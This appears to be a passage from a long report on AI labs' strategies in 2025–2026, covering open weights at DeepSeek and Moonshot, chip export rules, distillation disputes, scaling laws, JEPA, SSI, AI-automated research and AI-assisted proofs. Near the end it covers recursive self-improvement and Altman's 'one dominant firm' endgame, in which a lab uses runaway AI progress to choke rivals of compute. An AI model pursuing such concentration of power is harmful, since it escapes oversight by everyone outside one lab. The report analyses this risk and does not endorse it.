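The deals may also give Musk the influence he wanted, even without a leading model. He wrote that SpaceX could take back its computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement contained no such clause. According to the prospectus, either side can end the agreements for any reason with 90 days' notice.

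## DeepSeek and Moonshot: open weights under different pressures

Unlike SpaceX, which has enough computing power to rent some to competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot are short of it. Both still publish the weights of their best models. Liang Wenfeng committed DeepSeek to openness while his hedge fund was financing the company. Yang Zhilin built Moonshot with venture capital and at first argued against giving away a leading model. Comparing the two companies gives some idea of how much an open strategy depends on a founder who believes in it.

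### Liang's hedge fund and his beliefs

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a fund that uses mathematical models to decide what to trade. In 2021, before the US limited exports of AI chips to China, he began buying thousands of them from Nvidia. Fortune (2025) quotes a business partner who remembered him as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" and didn't take him seriously when he talked about a 10,000-chip cluster. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023, after Chinese regulators had cracked down on such funds. Fortune links the move into AI partly to that pressure.

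Liang gave only two interviews in DeepSeek's early years. In the first, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said the lab's models had no direct connection with finance. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes his plan as long-term basic research guided by curiosity.

In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said he thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was "between originality and imitation", rather than the one or two years people often cited. Most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama design and concentrated on applications. DeepSeek redesigned attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, so that it needed only 5–13% of the usual memory. The resulting model, V2, cost about one-seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo, and larger Chinese companies soon cut their prices.

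Originality also had a practical use, because a lab that cannot buy enough chips gains a lot from finding ways to use less computing power. Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to weaker model design and training, and half to less efficient use of data.

He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing its work, because secrecy gives only a temporary lead and the lasting asset is a team that can innovate. He added that engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

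High-Flyer's profits made this promise easier to keep, since no outside investor could ask when the research would make money. Tencent and Alibaba both tried to invest. In early 2025, Liang was still turning investors away, reportedly because he worried their money could change the lab's open approach (Nover, in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*).

### R1 changes the market

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Its MIT licence imposed almost no conditions, and DeepSeek expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs.

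A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Many of them had seen the training cost given as $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and left out research, salaries and buying the chips.

The release also changed what rivals did. Altman said within days that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and the company released two that August. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued for closed models in 2024 but released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Liang, until then almost unknown, appeared at a government symposium among grey-haired academics and the heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. DeepSeek has since released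 V3.1, V3.2 and V4, all with open weights.

### Yang Zhilin changes his mind

Yang studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and helped create Transformer-XL, an early method that let language models handle longer texts. In early 2024 Moonshot raised about $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, was known for reading very long documents, and the company advertised it heavily.

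Yang wanted to build AGI as much as Liang did, but he disagreed with him about openness. In an early 2024 interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, Yang predicted that closed models would win because they would attract talent and capital. He said that publishing a leading model would probably make no sense, and that labs that had fallen behind were more likely to do it.

A year later, DeepSeek's free app overtook Kimi within weeks. Moonshot cut its advertising, and in July 2025 it published the weights of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters and a design based closely on DeepSeek's V3. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote afterwards that the first reason for opening K2 was reputation, since a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention. He pointed out that outside developers had adapted the model to other hardware within a day. He also thought openness forced Moonshot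 to meet a higher standard, because a lab cannot hide a weak model behind a polished product once anyone can run it.

Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. It alarmed Washington because it combined frontier-level performance with open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. At a conference in Shanghai that month, a woman at Moonshot's booth told a visitor that this was "the next DeepSeek moment" (DigiChina's *Forum*). Moonshot was already worth $30 billion. It has since released a stronger open model, K3.1 Pro.

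Yang's 2024 argument still roughly fits what his company does. Moonshot's models lead the other open models but trail the best closed ones, so Moonshot is still one of the labs he expected to publish. If Kimi ever overtakes Claude, that will be a better test of his argument.

### Why openness suits a lab with few chips

When R1 became popular, DeepSeek could not serve everyone who wanted it, and in February 2025 it temporarily stopped selling developers more credit. A closed lab loses the customers it lacks the capacity to serve, but other companies can run an open-weight model on their own chips. These companies include American cloud providers, which have Nvidia hardware that Chinese labs cannot legally import. The lab earns little or nothing from this use, but it gains users it could not have served itself.

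Open weights also help with foreign customers who don't want to send data to China. Microsoft bans its employees from using DeepSeek's app, yet it offered R1 on its Azure cloud within days of the release. European buyers who want independence from American suppliers can also run the models on their own servers, though they still have to worry about bias or hidden flaws in the weights.

The Chinese government wants AI to spread quickly through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targeted more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and encouraged open-source development. Free models help AI spread, and many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected R1 to their internal systems, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

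Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed despite these pressures. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published many models but kept the weights of its largest Qwen3 model private. Both companies already have huge numbers of customers through their apps or cloud businesses, so they need free publicity less than a start-up does.

### How DeepSeek makes money from models it gives away

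In May 2026, Liang spoke to investors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. Huxiu, which published it, warned that software had transcribed the recording and that DeepSeek had not confirmed the text. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that a firm that had invested in DeepSeek said the transcript was genuine. Liang was asking the investors for money, so he had reason to make openness sound profitable.

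DeepSeek hosts its own models and sells access to them. Liang said it sets prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months, which he equated with roughly a sixfold profit. Anyone can host the same models and sell access, but he thinks outside hosts run them so much less efficiently that they cannot make money at DeepSeek's prices. If DeepSeek priced for a hundredfold profit, a host with twenty times its costs could undercut it.

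Releasing its model weights costs DeepSeek nothing only as long as its lead in efficiency is larger than its profit margin. Liang told investors that running the models probably cost Alibaba or Tencent several times what it cost DeepSeek. If they cut that to three times DeepSeek's cost, they could sell its models below its current prices and still make a profit.

### Chip limits and the November rule

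Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. By 2026 he was short of both money and chips. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. To train a model as large as the biggest American ones, it would need about 50,000 of the much newer GB300s, and Liang said that even all of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) he was then raising would not be enough.

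DeepSeek builds its own clusters. Huawei has allotted the company 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He added that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

Other Chinese labs, including Moonshot, have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business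 Times. DeepSeek may suffer less from this rule because it owns its clusters, but it still has to find chips for them.

A tighter limit on chips could make Moonshot either more open or less open. It would have more reason to let others run its models. But if it could release only one major model a year, its investors might want it to charge for that model for a while before giving it away.

### The dispute over distillation

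American labs say that Chinese competitors make up for their lack of chips partly by distillation, which here means training on the answers of a rival's model without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this soon after R1 came out. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

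If those numbers are right, distillation probably helped Moonshot more than DeepSeek, although a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable. Distillation can save a lab much of the work of producing good training examples, but it does not supply chips or a more efficient design. DeepSeek's work on attention came from its own researchers. Distillation also happens outside China; xAI trained a coding model on Claude's outputs.

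In July 2026 Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not a general ban on open weights. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit commercially if Chinese labs fell further behind. Three days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, had published an argument for open models and gathered support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for a letter on the subject.

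### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He based the estimate on benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

A gap of six months means roughly that closed models reached the same score six months earlier. The gap depends heavily on the test. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out models that American labs have built but not released, so the real gap is larger.

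Even so, three months is a small gap for labs with so much less computing power. Liang had told investors he wanted to cut the Chinese lag to six months or even three, using a fraction of the computing power, according to a summary on ifeng. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot reached that goal before DeepSeek did.

### What Liang still explains

Yang's case shows that a founder can adopt openness without believing in it from the start. A strong rival giving away its models, a shortage of chips and foreign customers' wariness of China were enough to move Moonshot to open weights. Liang drew a similar distinction when he told investors that openness at Zhipu, another Chinese lab, felt forced, while DeepSeek's was "our original intention".

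But some of the pressure on Moonshot came from Liang's beliefs. He had promised openness before anyone knew how large the rewards would be. R1 then drew users away from Moonshot and showed how much attention an open model could attract, and Moonshot opened its flagship model afterward.

Liang's beliefs also help explain how far DeepSeek takes openness. He said it would not, as Meta does, publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself. DeepSeek's MIT licence is looser than the one for Kimi K2, which requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. When millions of people began using DeepSeek after R1's release, the company made little effort to make money from them, and at one point it considered dropping its consumer products.

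DeepSeek's prices are the best evidence that it has sacrificed revenue. Liang thinks the company could double them and nearly double its revenue, because customers would use almost as much. Instead, it cut the price of V4 to a quarter of the original, and he says staff cheered in the company chat. Low prices also benefit DeepSeek by keeping other companies that host its models from competing. Liang calls this restraint a strategy and argues that AI may become such a large part of the economy that nobody who tries to keep all the profits will survive.

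He seems less worried than Altman or Amodei about what people might do with a powerful model. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting, though a meeting of that kind is weak evidence of whether he has such worries. If he doesn't, he lacks the main safety reason for keeping weights private.

High-Flyer's profits let Liang do without outside investors for only three years. In June 2026, under pressure from better-funded rivals, DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, which helped him keep control. He suspended a second round in July, days after his remarks to investors went viral (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).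 The round went ahead that autumn and reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan.

DeepSeek's new shareholders include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek has also hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai (China Money Network, *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL*, 2026). Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek's strongest future models would be open too. He now has to keep that promise while answering to shareholders who may prefer higher prices, which he has refused to charge.

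## Technical bets on the route to AGI

DeepSeek's engineers redesigned the attention mechanism partly because they could not buy enough chips. Most American labs put more effort into buying chips, because their leaders believed that scale mattered more than clever design. Leaders who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about how to build it. Amodei and Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but Amodei worked on ever larger language models, while Hassabis built his lab around games, planning and ideas from the brain.

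### The scaling hypothesis

Sutskever saw early that larger neural networks could perform better. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a network that recognised images far better than its competitors, partly because it was large for its time and they trained it on graphics chips. Amodei later recalled that one of the first things Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn".

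In 2017 Amodei wrote his own version of the idea in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had argued that clever techniques matter little compared with seven basic factors: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation stable. He meant this to apply to reinforcement learning as well as language.

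He was less sure than this suggests. When he first saw language models improve with scale in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the trend would lead to something like AGI. By 2026 he put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%.

### How the 2020 power law works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts real text, and falls as the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) measured how the loss changed across models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Amodei guided the project, and four of the paper's ten authors later co-founded Anthropic.

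The shape of the network barely mattered. Much more depended on its size, the amount of data and the computing power, or compute. If a lab divides its compute well between the model and the data, the loss follows a simple rule:

loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. To halve the loss, a lab needs 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. The table shows what this would cost if the first training run cost $10 million and computing never got cheaper:

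| Compute | Loss, compared with the first run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | $10 million |
| 10× | 89% | $100 million |
| 100× | 79% | $1 billion |
| 1,000× | 71% | $10 billion |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | $10 trillion |

An 11% cut in loss makes a large difference over a long passage because the small gains per token multiply. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.67, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 5% to about 7%. Over 100 tokens, the model then assigns the real text a probability more than 100 trillion times higher than before. The formula does not predict which abilities will come with that improvement, so the step from lower loss to AGI was always a guess.

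### What later work revised

Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. They recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict their measurements, in which the loss fell faster with more data than with more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues favored bigger models because they learn more from each token, so a lab could train a huge model and stop early.

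Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind study that Mensch helped to lead, overturned this advice. It recommended increasing model size and training data equally, so ten times the compute would mean about 3.2 times as much of each. The Chinchilla model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that equal scaling cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of four for much larger ones.

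Researchers also added a floor to the formula, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with scale. If the loss is 2.7 and the floor is 1.7, no amount of compute will halve the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had seen no flattening but wrote that the loss must eventually level off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the exponent differs between experiments, so the law describes the data it was fitted to and is not a universal theorem.

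Labs now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, but there is less public evidence that scaling this newer stage works. Patel pointed out to Amodei that nobody has published a scaling law for it like the one for pretraining. Amodei answered that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks, with scores rising steadily each time it multiplies the amount of training, though outsiders cannot check most of this.

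### Why the belief needs so much money

Each equal step in the table costs ten times as much as the one before, so a lab that believes in scaling soon needs more money than donors can give. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier model in late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars and predicted that it would soon approach $1 billion. OpenAI changed its legal structure to raise such sums, and Anthropic began selling Claude. According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from nothing at the start of 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Growth like that can pay for the next step, so a scaling lab has a strong reason to sell products even if its founders would rather do research.

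Amodei still spends more cautiously than some of his competitors because, he says, even a slight miscalculation could sink the company (Fortune, 2026). Labs have to commit to data centres long before those centres bring in revenue. A lab that orders chips for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth has half the income it planned and still owes the whole bill. Altman believes in scaling just as firmly but has accepted more of this risk, so belief in scaling explains why both labs need capital better than it explains how much each commits.

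DeepMind was also expensive to run, even though Hassabis doubted the hypothesis. He sold the company to Google largely for the computing power, which he used for different research.

### Hassabis's bet on learning, planning and the brain

Hassabis expected intelligence to come from systems that act, remember and plan. DeepMind's DQN, which played Atari games, stored its past moves and replayed them at random while it trained. Neuroscientists had seen something similar in rats, whose hippocampus replays recent experiences while they rest. In 2017, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and mastered all three by playing against itself. Two years later, MuZero was not given the rules and learned to predict the consequences of its moves well enough to plan ahead.

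AlphaGo studied human games, and its successors, AlphaZero and then MuZero, each needed less human knowledge than the program before. This progress looked like a path to general intelligence, but all three programs still needed a score and extensive practice. Language models avoided this by learning from what people had already written, and scaling them gave Amodei and Altman substantial early leads, according to VandeHei.

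Hassabis's bet did better from 2024. Labs found that reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaGo, made language models much stronger at mathematics and code, as DeepSeek showed publicly with R1. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's training method, helped the lab reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Hassabis and Amodei can both claim reinforcement learning as a success. DeepMind championed it when most language researchers ignored it, and Amodei's 2017 document listed it among the training objectives worth scaling. But DeepMind's game-playing programs did not start from a language model and never became general, which counts against the company's original plan.

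Hassabis has since moved part of the way towards scaling. In December 2025 he said that labs must push it to the maximum, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer were still missing, perhaps in continual learning, memory or long-term planning. Google DeepMind was then dividing its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas. His estimate is hard to test, because almost any important advance could later count as one of these breakthroughs.

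### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun goes further and calls language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that a model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Current models often notice a mistake and try another way, and they can run their code to see whether it works. Agents that complete long software projects are strong evidence that this argument fails in practice.

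LeCun's argument about data has held up better. By his rough count, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text, and most of what the child knows about objects and movement never appears in writing. Amodei partly agrees. He told Patel it is a real puzzle that models need trillions of tokens when people manage with far fewer words, though he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He compares training to something between a person's education and human evolution, which also took a very long time.

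### How a joint-embedding architecture works

The obvious way to learn about the physical world would be to predict the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next word. LeCun thinks this wastes effort. In a film of a car passing trees, nobody can predict how every leaf will move, but a model that predicts pixels has to try. His alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. As Metavert's *AMI Labs* explains, it predicts an abstract representation of the scene and ignores details that cannot be predicted. Training on video goes roughly like this:

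1. The training program takes a clip and hides part of it.
2. One network, an encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part.
4. A third network, the predictor, sees only the first representation and guesses the second.
5. The program measures how far the guess was from the target and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the gap.

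Because no step produces a picture, the encoders can omit the leaves and keep the position of the car. They could also produce the same numbers for every clip, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Researchers prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, or by penalising representations that vary too little.

A robot can use such a model to plan. The model's predictor takes a proposed action as input and estimates what the scene will look like afterwards. The robot encodes a picture of its goal, tries out many sequences of actions in the model, and chooses the one that is predicted to end nearest to the goal. It carries out the first action, takes a new picture and repeats the process. Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data. The robots succeeded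 in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple.

LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. He became executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of a French health-technology company, as chief executive, according to Fortune (2025). The company had hoped to raise €500 million, but by March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors.

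AMI's own statement of purpose is milder than LeCun's slogans. The company calls generative models "astonishingly successful" with language but says they work badly on noisy data from cameras and other sensors (Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026)). It wants models that predict how situations evolve and what effects actions have, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. AMI could be right to pursue this even if language models reach AGI first in office work and research. In December 2026, less than nine months had passed since its first big funding round, so it was too early to expect evidence either way.

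### Safe Superintelligence and its plan to sell nothing

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In Fortune (2024), the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the first product would be safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then, as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

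SSI's plan avoided the commercial pressure that scaling had put on OpenAI and Anthropic. It also depended on investors who would pay for years of secret work, as Google had paid for DeepMind's, and Sutskever's reputation was enough to attract them. SSI had no revenue or product when it raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

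In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever doubted that scaling alone would be enough to reach AGI. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research. He expected more compute to help, but not to repeat the leaps of the previous decade. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but has a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well.

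In the same interview, he weakened the promise to sell nothing. He said SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took longer than expected, or because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. The second reason is much the same as Altman's argument for iterative deployment.

In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to supply chips that would increase its computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Doing research first and scaling up afterwards is consistent with what he told Patel. But it also means that an independent lab with an original idea ended up needing large amounts of computing power, like every other lab. Nvidia said it had seen significant research milestones, though it has a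 commercial interest in SSI as its chip supplier.

A month later Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, said that the company would launch its first model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that investors were pressing for progress, and speculation that the model could update its own weights as it read. This would be a real advance, because today's models keep the same weights after training and hold new information only temporarily. SSI does not seem to have launched the model by early December, and it has published no research that outsiders could use to judge the bet.

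### Coding agents that do AI research

The newest bet is that AI will help labs find the missing breakthroughs. A coding agent can write an experiment, run it, read the results and change the code. If such agents speed up research enough, the result is recursive self-improvement. Code suits this plan because a computer can check much of it, which provides the rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Companies also pay well for coding agents, so a lab can earn money from the tools it uses to speed up its own research.

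Anthropic seems to rely on this bet most. In its October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Amodei wants mandatory waits between generations of models because of the same prospect.

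OpenAI has bet just as openly on automating AI research. In October 2025 Altman set goals of building an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Google had an early success with AlphaEvolve, which found a way to shorten Gemini's training by about 1%, but its engineers said the company had neglected coding.

Amodei calls the share of code that AI writes a "very weak criterion". He told Patel that a model can write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, which also include testing and setting up systems. Patel objected that compilers (programs that translate code for machines) have long written nearly all the instructions computers run, and said in February that he had not seen the flood of new software that such productivity should produce.

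The figures from Anthropic partly support his view. Code per engineer has risen 45-fold since 2024, but METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. Research also requires people to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and work out what the results mean. If coding took up half of a project, instant coding could at most double its speed. AI has to take over choosing experiments and interpreting results as well to speed up research further, so the rise from 1% to 26% matters more than the amount of code.

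This bet has the best recent results, since a doubling is already a large effect, but it has not yet produced the runaway improvement that its boldest supporters expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks that superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year if trends continue.

### What the mathematical proofs settle

Between July and November 2026, language models helped solve several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain equations can be reversed (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In September, an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down (Scientific American).

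On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. It would have filled more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). A day later, the Lean community declared "full confidence" in it (Slashdot, 2026, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*). Within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

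These results rule out the idea that language models can only recombine known answers, since nobody knew the answers. They also show that even the models' developers can badly misjudge the pace of progress. In August, Claude had raised a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic wrote that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Anthropic may have been right about the techniques, but the proof came about three months later.

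These results support pure scaling less clearly. The labs trained these models with reinforcement learning as well as on text, and proofs are ideal for Hassabis's kind of learning because a proof checker can reject every wrong step. Outsiders don't know how much each ingredient contributed, so they can conclude only that the combination works.

The human contribution matters too. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing about a method that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were using. OpenAI denied that it had. If people still choose the approach, the models are very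 capable collaborators but not yet independent researchers.

Mathematics is also the most favorable case for current methods, because proofs can be checked. Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he already saw skills transferring to them from tasks that can be checked. That transfer is uneven even within mathematics, where a correct proof is easier to reward than a clear one. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude, on a long-standing problem about the six-dimensional sphere, "so poorly written".

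LeCun's prediction about language models now looks wrong for mathematics and software. Proving theorems doesn't test his claims about robots and learning from cameras, because it requires neither. It also doesn't refute Sutskever's complaint that models learn far less efficiently than people do, because a model can prove a great theorem after training on more mathematics than any person could read.

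### Labs that copied a competitor's bet

OpenAI began by following DeepMind. Its early projects included a program that beat professionals at the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. It then closed its robotics team and put most of its resources into language models. These were built on the transformer, which Google's researchers had invented. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google merged its labs and put Hassabis in charge of a language model. Google followed its competitors again on coding, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon was about as good a coding agent as Anthropic's best models.

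LeCun clashed with Meta's leadership over the direction of research, according to Axios. Zuckerberg meanwhile hired people from the labs that were ahead and had them build Muse Spark. SpaceX paid to enter coding through Cursor. Anthropic has changed its bet least, perhaps because the other companies moved towards its position.

This copying suggests that a leader's belief about method can direct a large lab for several years, until a competitor's results make that belief too hard to maintain. The sharpest disagreements about method now come from AMI Labs and SSI, which together raised more than $8 billion before either had a product.

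## How each lab expects superintelligence to end well

If AI takes over the research that produces better AI, one lab could pull far ahead before anyone outside it knows. In 2026, several lab leaders published plans for this scenario. Their plans conflict on whether the leading lab should share its model, wait, stop or carry on.

### Theories of victory, stated and unstated

In military strategy, a theory of victory explains how a set of actions will win the war. An AI lab's theory of victory explains how the arrival of superintelligence will end well. A promise to build safe models is only part of that explanation, because another lab might build an unsafe model. The theory also has to cover what will restrain everyone else and who will control the technology afterwards.

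Some leaders have never explained how they expect superintelligence to end well, but outsiders can try to infer it from what their companies do. They can ask what the leaders would have to expect for their costliest decisions to make sense, then check the answer against other decisions. Musk, for example, hopes that a truth-seeking AI will want humanity to survive, but his conduct is better evidence of how he thinks companies should behave until then. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and someone who expected the first company with superintelligence to control everyone else would be unlikely to supply two of the front-runners. His proposal that labs test one another's models also suggests that he expects several strong companies to survive and watch each other. A simpler explanation of the rentals is that SpaceX had spare chips and wanted the money.

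Liang's promise to publish DeepSeek's strongest models implies that he thinks the world is no worse off when everyone has them, but a founder who had never considered the question might make the same promise. Mensch doesn't expect AI to become godlike, so a good outcome for him is mostly that Europe owns some of it.

### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October 2026 Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff. The report comes from The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which relied on two people who knew what he had said. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, gives the details:

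- **An inspection agency.** An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would enforce safety standards for AI.
- **A merger.** The leading labs would combine, or pool their results, and supply new models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan" because Hassabis had suggested something like CERN about ten years earlier.
- **One dominant firm.** The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to deprive all the others of computing power. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky.

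Altman favored the inspection agency. He said the single-firm ending was clearly bad and he had included it only for completeness. He wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which path to promote. But he said an agency or a merger would take coordination on a huge scale, and OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it in the meantime.

Altman had already proposed such an agency in 2023, with Brockman and Sutskever, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. According to Huxiu, they wanted it to inspect systems, demand audits and track the use of computing power and electricity. This could work if frontier training still needs huge data centres that inspectors can find, and if every country that has them lets the inspectors in.

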